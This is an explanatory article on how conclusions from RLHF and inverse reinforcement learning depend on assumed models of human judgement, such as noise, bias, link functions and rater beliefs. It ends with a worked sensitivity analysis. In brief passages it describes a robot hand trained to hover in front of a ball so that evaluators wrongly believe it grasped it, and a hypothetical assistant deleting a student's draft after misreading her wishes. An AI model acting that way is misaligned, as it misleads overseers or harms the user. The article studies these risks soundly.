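# Sensitivity Analysis over Alternative Models of Human Judgement in AI Training

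## What does an AI system assume about people when it learns from their judgements?

Sensitivity analysis over alternative models of human judgement is a method for finding out how far the results of AI training depend on assumptions about the people who supplied the training data. Developers often cannot write down what they want an AI system to do. Politeness in a chatbot, or a safe grip in a robot arm, is hard to put into code, so developers train the system on human judgements. People pick the better of two answers, give ratings, or demonstrate the task themselves. To infer what people want from this behaviour, a training method needs a human judgement model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices, ratings or actions depend on what the person wants. Developers usually have no way to check this model against what people actually want, because nobody can observe that directly.

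Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying to score highly. A reward is a number given to each outcome or response that represents how much people want it. A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions or responses. For a chatbot, the policy gives the probability of each possible reply to a prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the reward from people's comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, but we don't know whether this was because of the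 name, the caution or the extra length. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward of a response. They then adjust the chatbot's policy so that its responses score well, with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the approach up to deep neural networks. Their contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per choice.

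Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's observed behaviour rather than from their judgements. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three usual assumptions about that behaviour: the person acts perfectly, takes better actions with exponentially higher probability, or balances reward against keeping their actions varied. All three are far simpler than real human behaviour, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write down an error-free model outside very narrow domains.

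### The standard formula

For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. With the rationality parameter β written in, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and β is how reliably people choose the one with the higher reward. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the higher-reward response when β is very large. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

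Suppose 75% of people prefer A. Then exp(β × gap) must equal 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the reward gap is (ln 3)/β, or about 1.10/β. The gap is 1.10 if β is 1, 2.20 if β is 0.5, and 0.27 if β is 4. These pairs all fit the votes equally well, because the votes determine only the product of β and the gap. The votes also don't determine the zero point, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences unchanged. The formula in Liu and colleagues' survey has no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

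If β is the same for every person and every question, its value only sets the units of reward and doesn't affect the ranking of responses. If β varies, the ranking can be wrong. Xing (2026) explains in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a vote might split 50–50 either because the two answers are about equally good or because one is much better in a way that raters cannot easily see. The second can happen when one answer is fluent but contains a subtle error. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a small reward gap.

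It is hard to measure how much β varies between people, because the true gap must be known from some other source. Xing found a dataset where this is possible. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, and the experimenter had set the angles. The estimated β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, a factor of six. Judging chatbot answers is a very different task, and β may vary less there, but preference data have no comparable measure of the true gap with which to check.

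### Noise and bias

A noise model is an assumption about random errors, which favour no particular kind of answer. For example, someone rating films on a phone may accidentally tap one star too few on one occasion and one too many on another. Averaging over many such ratings recovers the intended rating. A bias model is an assumption about systematic errors, which push answers in a definite direction. For example, diners may think the same wine tastes better when the waiter pours it from a more expensive bottle. Averaging over a thousand diners gives a precise estimate, but one that still includes the effect of the bottle.

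Bradley-Terry is a noise model in which β sets the amount of noise. Christiano and colleagues added a second source of noise by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They reasoned that people keep making slips even when the right choice is obvious. This assumption raises the reward gap implied by a 75% vote from 1.10/β to about 1.25/β. For a 94% vote, the gap rises from 2.75/β to 4.49/β, an increase of more than half.

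Bias is harder to detect because the model can fit biased votes as well as unbiased ones. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, β is 1, and B comes in a familiar format that raters like enough to add 1 to its score. About 62% of them will choose B. If every response gets some bonus of this kind, large or small, Bradley-Terry can fit the votes perfectly by adding the bonus to the reward, and a chatbot trained on that reward learns the format. Xing proves more generally that if raters can have arbitrary biases of this kind, any assignment of rewards can reproduce the observed vote shares. More votes or a larger reward model therefore can't, on their own, show which assignment is right.

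*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues on similar grounds against using a single fixed β for all feedback, because real biases depend on context and have a structure that uniform noise lacks. The paper also cautions that correcting a bias overrules people's stated preferences, which risks paternalism. For example, a rater who favours short answers may be rating carelessly or may actually prefer them.

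### Why good predictions do not validate the model

Engineers normally test a statistical model by hiding some of the data and checking whether the model predicts it. A model of human judgement can pass that test and still be wrong about what people want, because the data contains only their choices, and doesn't show how much of each choice was preference and how much was error.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student may have wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, as people commonly do. Or the student may put too much weight on the short term and enjoy the late nights for their own sake. Both explanations fit the student's behaviour, but an assistant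 that believed the second might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. They consider a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. For example, a diner chooses between two restaurants, one good on 80% of visits and the other on 40%, but fails to notice half of the good meals. This diner behaves exactly like an unbiased one, with the same starting beliefs and the same way of learning, in a town where the figures are 40% and 20%. However long the observer watches, no test based on the visits can distinguish the two diners better than guessing. In this example, the restaurants rank the same in both towns. A diner who mistook bad meals for good ones more often than they recognised good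 ones would also match an unbiased diner in some other town, but the ranking there would be reversed.

Intervening can help an observer tell a biased user from an unbiased one. Biechy and colleagues show that if the observer makes the chosen option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and stays. But this test doesn't work for every type of bias. A diner who overlooks good meals but notices every bad one would leave just as an unbiased diner would, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

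Economists face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together determine behaviour, and explains why nobody can infer all three from behaviour without further restrictions. The player's beliefs in a game become much easier to infer when the analyst can take the reward as known from outside the behaviour, such as 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

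### Planners, rewards and Occam's razor

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without assumptions, the ambiguity is total. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, confusion and bias. They also grant the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so further watching could add nothing. The observer must then find the planner and the reward that together produce this behaviour.

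Suppose a woman buys coffee every morning. In the fully rational decomposition, the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward, so she buys coffee because she wants it. The fully anti-rational decomposition reverses both signs, so coffee is what she wants least and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward. In the indifferent decomposition, the reward is zero everywhere, and her planner has her buy coffee whatever the reward is. All three fit her behaviour exactly. Because a planner's choices need not depend on the reward, as in the indifferent case, any reward is compatible with any behaviour.

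An AI system acting on her behalf could therefore do badly whatever policy it follows. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available one under a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy, some reward the system cannot rule out gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough to generate the behaviour, and each of the three decompositions above needs only a line or two more, so all three are close to the minimum length. They argue that a sensible decomposition needs a much longer program. In one well-known experiment, for example, the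 last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition of this behaviour must specify how much of each price is error, and the prices alone do not contain that information.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, with an argument but no proof. One fair objection is that a sensible account of human wants, though complicated, need not be more complicated than its rivals. Behaviour comes from a messy brain, and the shortest program that generates it might well include the person's real wants and biases. This is a serious objection to the conjecture, but it does little to rule out a reversal of signs. If we negate the reward in the sensible decomposition and have the planner negate it back before acting, the behaviour is identical and the program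 is only a few symbols longer. A preference for simplicity could favour the right version only by that small difference, and no amount of data would widen it.

The reversal can also occur in ordinary behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. The call is the same in both cases, although the two rewards are exact opposites. People who know Alice would decide between them fairly easily, using shared beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

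### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues investigated how few such assumptions are needed. They used a neural network to learn the planner from demonstrations, so that they would not have to choose a bias model by hand. To make the problem solvable, they first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out the reversal of signs, so they tried adding one of two further assumptions: that the researcher knows the person's reward on some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. They built in the second assumption by training the network to imitate an optimal planner before showing it any real demonstrations.

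Shah and colleagues could check the answers because the demonstrators were simulated. The twelve demonstrators moved around small grids with rewards and penalties on seven squares. Some were perfect planners; others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. The middle column below shows how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum, averaged over the twelve demonstrators. The last column shows how often the inferred planner and reward together predicted a demonstrator's actions on new grids, as a range across demonstrators.

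| Model of the demonstrator | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect | 67.0% | 54–62% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 54–63% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 55–63% |
| Learned, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% | 56–64% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% | 62–73% |
| Assumed near-perfect, exact planning in place of the network | 71.9% | 20–26% |

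On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. With neither aid (fifth row), the network predicted every demonstrator better than any other method did, but the reward it inferred was nearly worthless. That reward scored 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, as one would expect if the planner had accounted for all of the behaviour and left the reward nothing to explain, which is close to the indifferent decomposition. The method in the last row made the worst predictions in the table but inferred a far better reward. Anyone choosing among these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

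Shah and colleagues were themselves lukewarm about the approach. For a perfect demonstrator, exact planning with the right model recovered 98.1% of the available reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%, so the network's inaccuracy cancelled much of the benefit of adapting. Better networks could close that gap, but the approach would still need the extra assumptions, and the information in the middle column isn't available for real people.

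Wrongly assuming a perfect demonstrator also did more harm than wrongly assuming a noisy one. Assuming a perfect demonstrator scored 87.3% when the demonstrator was perfect and 8.5% when the same demonstrator was noisy. Assuming a noisy one scored 73.9% and 90.7%, respectively. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) therefore ask whether a roughly accurate model of behaviour is enough in practice or whether it has to be highly accurate.

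Sensitivity analysis addresses that question case by case, without requiring the analyst to defend one model as true. The analyst takes several models of human judgement that the evidence cannot rule out, repeats the inference under each, and reports how the learned reward, the trained policy and the safety conclusions change. If a conclusion reverses, the analyst identifies the assumption responsible.

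## Which alternative models of human judgement are worth comparing?

An analyst can build useful alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model by changing one of its assumptions at a time. The model assumes that votes follow a logistic curve, that people record the answer they meant to give, and that they know their options, understand them and have a preference. For robots and other systems that act over many steps, the usual version also assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward collected during it. These assumptions can fail separately, and some failures do far more damage than others. The rationality parameter β may also vary between people, as Xing found.

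### The curve from reward to votes

The link function is the curve that turns a reward difference into a probability of choice. The logistic curve flattens out gradually, so a near-unanimous vote implies a very large gap in reward. A straight line is a simple alternative:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/2 + (r(A) − r(B))/4, cut off at 0 and 1

Dividing by 4 makes the line match the logistic curve for small gaps when β = 1. A 75% vote then implies a gap of 1.00 under the line, compared with 1.10 under the curve, and a 94% vote implies a gap of 1.76, compared with 2.75.

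The two curves agree about which of two responses is better, because the majority's choice has the higher reward under both, but they can disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a chatbot can answer cautiously, or in a bold style that gives a brilliant answer one time in three and a bad one otherwise. 94% of raters prefer the brilliant answer to the cautious one, and 75% prefer the cautious answer to the bad one. Under the logistic curve, the bold style earns (2.75 − 2 × 1.10)/3, or about 0.18, more reward on average than the cautious answer, so the chatbot should be bold. Under the straight line it earns 0.08 less, so the chatbot should be cautious.

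Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that a wrong link function can bias the inferred reward and misalign the policy trained on it. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports this in simulation, where most algorithms performed significantly worse when they assumed a logistic link but the true link was linear.

The votes provide a partial check on the link. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the logistic curve predicts that 90% will prefer A to C, while the straight line predicts 100%. Sometimes no curve of this kind fits because the group's preferences are circular. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

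In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley-Terry training in such cases finds the closest available match to the true vote shares, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the circular example, all three answers get the same reward if each pair is compared equally often. If the pair A and B appears ten times as often as the others, the fitted ranking is A, C, B, even though two-thirds of raters prefer C to A. If B and C is the frequent pair, the ranking is B, A, C. The raters' opinions are the same in each case, so the rankings differ only because of how often each pair is compared.

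### Random flips

People sometimes click the wrong button. If they record the opposite of what they meant with probability ε, and P is the share who really prefer A, the observed share is:

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)

Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a random answer, which is equivalent to ε = 5% because a random answer is right half the time. Ignoring flips makes the inferred gaps too small but doesn't change the ranking, provided that ε is below one half and is the same for every pair.

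Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped labels in a public dataset of human comparisons and trained two reward models on it. Flipping 16% of labels halved the average reward gap in the model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in the model with 2 billion parameters took 33%. Accuracy barely changed at low flip rates, falling 0.9 percentage points at 10%. This is expected from the formula, since accuracy depends on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap.

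Flipped labels do more harm when the two answers are close in quality. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, whereas reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. People presumably make mistakes most often when two answers are close, but they don't get every close pair backwards, so this experiment is better read as a worst case than as a realistic error rate.

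### Reward collected, or distance from the best course

When people compare two clips of a robot, the usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the clip falls short of the best course available. Write S for the partial return and V for the most reward obtainable from a given point onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

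regret = V(start) − (S + V(end))

Either quantity can go into the logistic formula, with higher partial return or lower regret making a clip more likely to win.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its destination, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. After driving towards the destination, the van has three steps left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After driving away, it has seven steps left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

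Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who watched a van cross a grid of roads, coins and obstacles. The experimenters had taught them the dollar value of each event, so the reward was known and predictive accuracy could help decide between the models. Regret fit better than partial return, scoring 0.57 against 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. Neither fit well, since these scores correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively.

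The choice between partial return and regret matters when a task can end at different times. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the van gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so votes based on partial return would be identical with or without the added 2, and we could not tell from them whether the van should arrive. Votes based on regret would change because the van's best course has changed.

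*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but engineers assume partial return, the trained "reward" measures how much worse each action is than the best one available at that moment. The best action always scores 0 and the rest score below 0, so a policy that maximises the total still behaves well. Small estimation errors can spoil this by making the scores around some loop of actions add up to more than 0, which the policy can collect forever by repeating the loop. Knox and colleagues found the mistaken assumption fairly harmless once they had dealt with this problem.

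*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) adds a third candidate for situations involving luck. In this change-in-expected-return model, people judge by S + V(end) − V(start), so they give credit for good luck. They would approve of buying a lottery ticket that happened to win, while people judging by regret would still call it a bad decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that these distinctions largely disappear in most chatbot training because each comparison involves a single response. The distinctions would matter again for AI agents trained on comparisons of long sequences of actions.

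### Short-sightedness and the illusion of control

Demonstrations raise a further problem, because people may plan badly for what they want. A standard planner values a reward r that arrives t steps from now at γ^t × r, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Myopia means using a γ that is too low. For example, a person with γ = 0.7 will take a treat worth 10 now over a health benefit worth 30 in five steps' time, because the benefit feels worth only about 5. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 will conclude that the benefit is worth less than 13 to them, under half its true value.

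Illusion of control means overestimating one's influence over chance events. A simple way to model it is to raise the probability of each outcome to a power greater than 1, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. With a power of 2, a 70% chance of success becomes about 84%. Suppose a climber takes a shortcut that succeeds 70% of the time and is worth 10 when it does. If the climber judges the odds correctly, taking the shortcut implies that they value a fall at no worse than about −23. If they believe the odds are 84%, they could value a fall as low as −54. An AI system trained on such demonstrations without allowing for the illusion could badly underestimate how much people mind an accident. Experiments with simulated planners give some idea of how much damage such errors do.

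### Options the person never considered

A choice shows what someone wants only in relation to the alternatives. If C is the set of options a person considers, the usual formula for the chance that they choose option c is:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

When raters compare two chatbot answers, C contains just those two answers and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With demonstrations, nobody records what else the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed its flashy packaging but not a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

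Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind on four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those they had considered, and a robot inferred the reward using a different set of routes. The table shows how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct set, averaged over 24 trials per row. A negative number means the wrong set happened to help. "Best route" means the best one in either set.

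| Routes the robot assumed | Had the person considered the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.040 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.040 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median was 0 in every row, so the large average in the last row comes from a few severe cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In one such case, the simulated person had considered only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route but not the other poor one, and every other route in it was shorter and crossed less lava. To the robot, the person seemed to have picked the worst route available, so it inferred that they wanted long journeys through lava, the opposite of the true reward.

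The first two rows cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the person would give the same demonstration from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. But this result is an average over many possible errors, and an analyst with a single dataset may have any one of them. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as a real person might if they thought "goal" meant the end of the task. The robot allowed for routes that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and its regret was 0.666.

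Freedman, Shah and Dragan suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt. A large set usually includes something worse than the person's choice, which makes a complete reversal less likely. But this advice fails in the peanut example, where the shopper chose the only packet they noticed. The robot's larger set contained nothing worse than that packet, so the robot still got their tastes backwards.

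### Mistaken beliefs about what the AI did

A rater can also know the options but misunderstand them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of it. Engineers who take this feedback at face value will train the hand to hover in front of the ball, but if they know what the evaluators believed, they can attribute the reward to grasping.

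Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree and each with a worth to the rater:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × worth of feature)

rated value = Σ (strength the rater believes × worth of feature)

A human belief model specifies the believed strengths for everything the rater sees. An analyst can use it to infer worths from ratings, though sometimes only partly. Suppose a rater who sees a program pass its tests always believes it is correct. From the ratings, the analyst can infer what the two features are worth together, but not what the rater would think of a program that passes its tests and is wrong. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when there is no such ambiguity, which happens if the rater's beliefs are varied enough to account for every combination of features that can occur.

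Nobody knows exactly which features a rater has in mind, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if it can represent all the true values and ratings that the other allows. For example, the analyst may not know whether evaluators care about the hand touching the ball or lifting it. A model that includes beliefs about both features covers either kind of evaluator, since the irrelevant feature can have a worth of 0. If the covering model is also complete, the analyst can use it in place of the true one without deciding which candidate is right.

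For sensitivity analysis, this could replace several runs with one, but a model with more features needs more varied feedback. In the example, evaluators would have to rate some clips in which they believe the hand touched the ball without lifting it. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test the idea.

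### Answers without a preference

Some people have no preference and answer anyway. If a share q of raters are in this position, and a share g of them happen to pick A, the observed vote is:

(1 − q)P + qg

If g is one half, this is ordinary noise. If people with no opinion tend to pick the longer answer, it is a bias towards length.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such answers in PRISM's scores for chatbot replies and in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of US annotators' 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful English-language prompts were. One PRISM participant saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference, and that in 14 others people had made up their minds on the spot.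 These figures describe only the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' own reading of each one. It remains unclear how common inconsistency is overall. For similar exchanges in PRISM, they report a rate of 20% in one count and 55% in another, much larger count.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects safety labels. For each PluriHarms annotator, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared this with the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points.

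The 13 points are the difference between the two halves of the panel, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. A simulation in the paper's appendix drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, with ratings above 50 counting as harmful. It found 17 reversals when only consistent annotators voted and 11 when only inconsistent ones did, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The filter may also remove some of the better judges, because an annotator who carefully separates mild from serious prompts within a theme will look less consistent than one who gives the whole theme the same score. Still, a 13-point difference between two halves of the same panel is large enough that an analyst should run the inference with and without the inconsistent annotators.

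### How to set limits on the plausible set

The plausible set is the range of human judgement models that the analyst cannot rule out. Without evidence to limit the set, almost any conclusion would change under at least one model in it. Developers can get this evidence by adding a few questions to raters' existing tasks.

Asking people the same question twice limits how much noise a model can plausibly assume. Suppose people give the same answer both times on 82% of repeated pairs. If everyone has a preference and occasionally slips, the slip rate is 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If some people have no preference and guess while the rest never slip, 36% of people guess. The analyst should therefore include both possibilities, along with mixtures of the two. Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish them, since both predict that all three answers will agree 73% of the time. With four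 answers, the predictions differ slightly, at 66% and 69% respectively.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of questions, with at least 20 others in between and 15–20 repeats per annotator. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. With twenty repeats, an observed agreement of 82% for one annotator would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so it is safer to use the results for the whole group.

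Comparing ratings of reworded questions can help separate noise from bias. In PluriHarms, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart to two versions of a question about finding security flaws in software, but the average scores differed by 1 point. For two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages differed by 15 points. Wording added noise in the first example and shifted ratings in one direction in the second. An analyst could use the 15 points as a starting estimate of how large a wording bias might be. This assumes that the two versions mean the same thing, which one researcher judged in this study.

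Order tests work in a similar way. If 60% of people choose A when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second, then coming first adds about 0.2/β to an answer's apparent reward, and A's real advantage is also about 0.2/β. Always showing A first and ignoring the effect of order would double A's apparent advantage.

Expert samples help with errors that ordinary raters make every time, such as missing a bug in a program. The analyst gives experts a small share of the questions and plenty of time, then uses the difference between their answers and the raters' to estimate an upper limit on the bias. Some of that difference may reflect the experts' own preferences rather than the raters' errors. Agreement can be low even on ordinary questions. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in a widely used dataset only 56% of the time, and the dataset's own researchers and annotators had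 agreed on 63%. The simplest check for overlooked options and mistaken beliefs is to ask people what alternatives they considered and what they think the AI did.

People's explanations of their own choices have limits too. After participants had chosen between two answers, Wu sometimes showed them the other answer, labelled as the one they had picked, and asked them to justify it. The 50 participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that a sensible explanation is poor evidence of a stable preference. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since someone can miss a swap and still choose the same way next time.

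The consistency tests cannot detect a person who misreads the question the same way every time. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can pass every repeat, rewording and order test, but averaging their answers produces a score that measures neither quality. To find these cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether people from different groups answer a question differently even when they are alike on the quality it is meant to measure. A bias that everyone shares is even harder to detect. If all raters, including experts, are reliably more impressed by confident answers, their responses will be consistent and the groups will agree. The analyst then has to choose a range for that bias on grounds other than these checks, and say so when reporting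 the results.

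## How is the sensitivity analysis carried out and reported?

After gathering evidence about the plausible set, an analyst can carry out the sensitivity analysis in six steps:

1. State the conclusion at stake in a form that could turn out to be false. "The new policy is better than the old one" will do, but "the reward model is reliable" is too vague.
2. Write down the plausible set, and the reasons for its limits, before seeing any results.
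3. Infer the reward again under each model in the set, using the same data and training settings. If the conclusion is about a trained policy, train that again too.
4. Put the inferred rewards on a common scale, because a reward of 2 under one model may mean the same as a reward of 4 under another.
5. Repeat the fits with resampled data and different random seeds, which are the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. This shows how much the results vary when the human judgement model stays the same.
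6. Report the range of results and the tipping points. A tipping point is the value of an assumption at which the conclusion reverses.

An analyst who sees the results before choosing which models to include can dismiss a model that changes the conclusion as implausible, or add models that don't change it until the conclusion looks safe. The analyst can still run a model that comes to mind later, as long as the report labels it as a late addition. In *Discussion on "Transparency in Structural Research"*, Tamer recommends first weakening the assumptions that readers are likely to find least convincing, even if the data then no longer give a single answer.

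### A worked example

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and B to answer C 88% of the time. A developer has to choose between a steady policy that always gives B and a risky policy that gives A 73% of the time and C otherwise. The conclusion at stake is that the risky policy is better. If p is its chance of giving A, it beats the steady policy when:

p > (r(B) − r(C)) / (r(A) − r(C))

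The table shows the reward gaps and the required chance of A under eight models of human judgement. The first six use the logistic curve with β = 1. In the rows with a length bonus, raters give A extra credit for being long, and the analyst subtracts that credit to get the reward.

| Human judgement model | r(A) − r(B) | r(B) − r(C) | Chance of A needed | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.85 | 1.99 | 70.2% | Risky |
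| 5% of labels flipped | 0.96 | 2.47 | 72.1% | Risky |
| 10% of labels flipped | 1.10 | 3.66 | 76.9% | Steady |
| Length bonus of 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.99 | 72.7% | Risky |
| 5% flipped, length bonus of 0.10 | 0.86 | 2.47 | 74.3% | Steady |
| Length bonus of 1.00 | −0.15 | 1.99 | Impossible | Steady |
| Straight-line link | 0.80 | 1.52 | 65.5% | Risky |
| Straight-line link, 10% flipped | 1.00 | 1.90 | 65.5% | Risky |

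If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the observed 70% corresponds to a true share of (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 75%, and the observed 88% corresponds to 97.5%. The logistic curve is nearly flat at 97.5%, so the gap between B and C grows by 84%, while the gap between A and B grows by only 30%. The ranking is still A, B, C, but C is now so much worse than before that a 73% chance of A no longer makes up for the risk of getting C.

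The choice of policy changes at a flip rate of 6.4%, or at a length bonus of 0.11 if there are no flips. Such a small bonus would make people choose the longer of two equally good answers only about 53% of the time. The ranking of A and B is much less sensitive, reversing only when the bonus exceeds 0.85. β has no tipping point here because it only sets the units of reward. Reporting these numbers lets readers apply their own beliefs about raters. A reader who puts the flip rate at 3% and thinks raters ignore length can accept the risky policy, but one who suspects that raters slightly prefer longer answers can't.

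The votes limit the flip rate to 12%, because at any higher rate fewer than 88% of people would appear to prefer B to C even if everyone really did. Published estimates of label noise can be far higher, such as the 39% that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 321,600 human comparisons. A uniform flip rate of 39% would keep every vote share between 39% and 61%, so it can't apply to a pair like B and C. Errors at that overall rate would have to be concentrated in the harder comparisons, as the same paper argues they typically are.

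Asking people to compare A with C would narrow the set further. Bradley-Terry predicts that 94% will choose A with no flips, and 89% with 10% flips. A few hundred votes could start to distinguish these two cases. But more votes would not reveal the length bonus.

### One assumption at a time, or several together

Varying one assumption at a time takes relatively few training runs and shows which assumption caused a change. Suppose there are four assumptions, each with a default value and two alternatives. Varying them separately takes nine models, whereas running every combination takes 81. With five seeds per model, that is 45 training runs compared with 405.

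Varying one assumption at a time can miss a reversal. In the table, 5% flips and a length bonus of 0.10 each leave the risky policy ahead, but together they put the steady policy ahead. This method can also make an assumption look more important than it is. Flips reverse the choice under the logistic curve but not under the straight line, where correcting for 10% flips multiplies both gaps by 1.25.

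The analyst should leave out combinations of assumptions that contradict the evidence. For example, either a 10% slip rate or a 36% share of guessers would explain why raters repeat 82% of their answers, but if both were true, raters would repeat only 70%.

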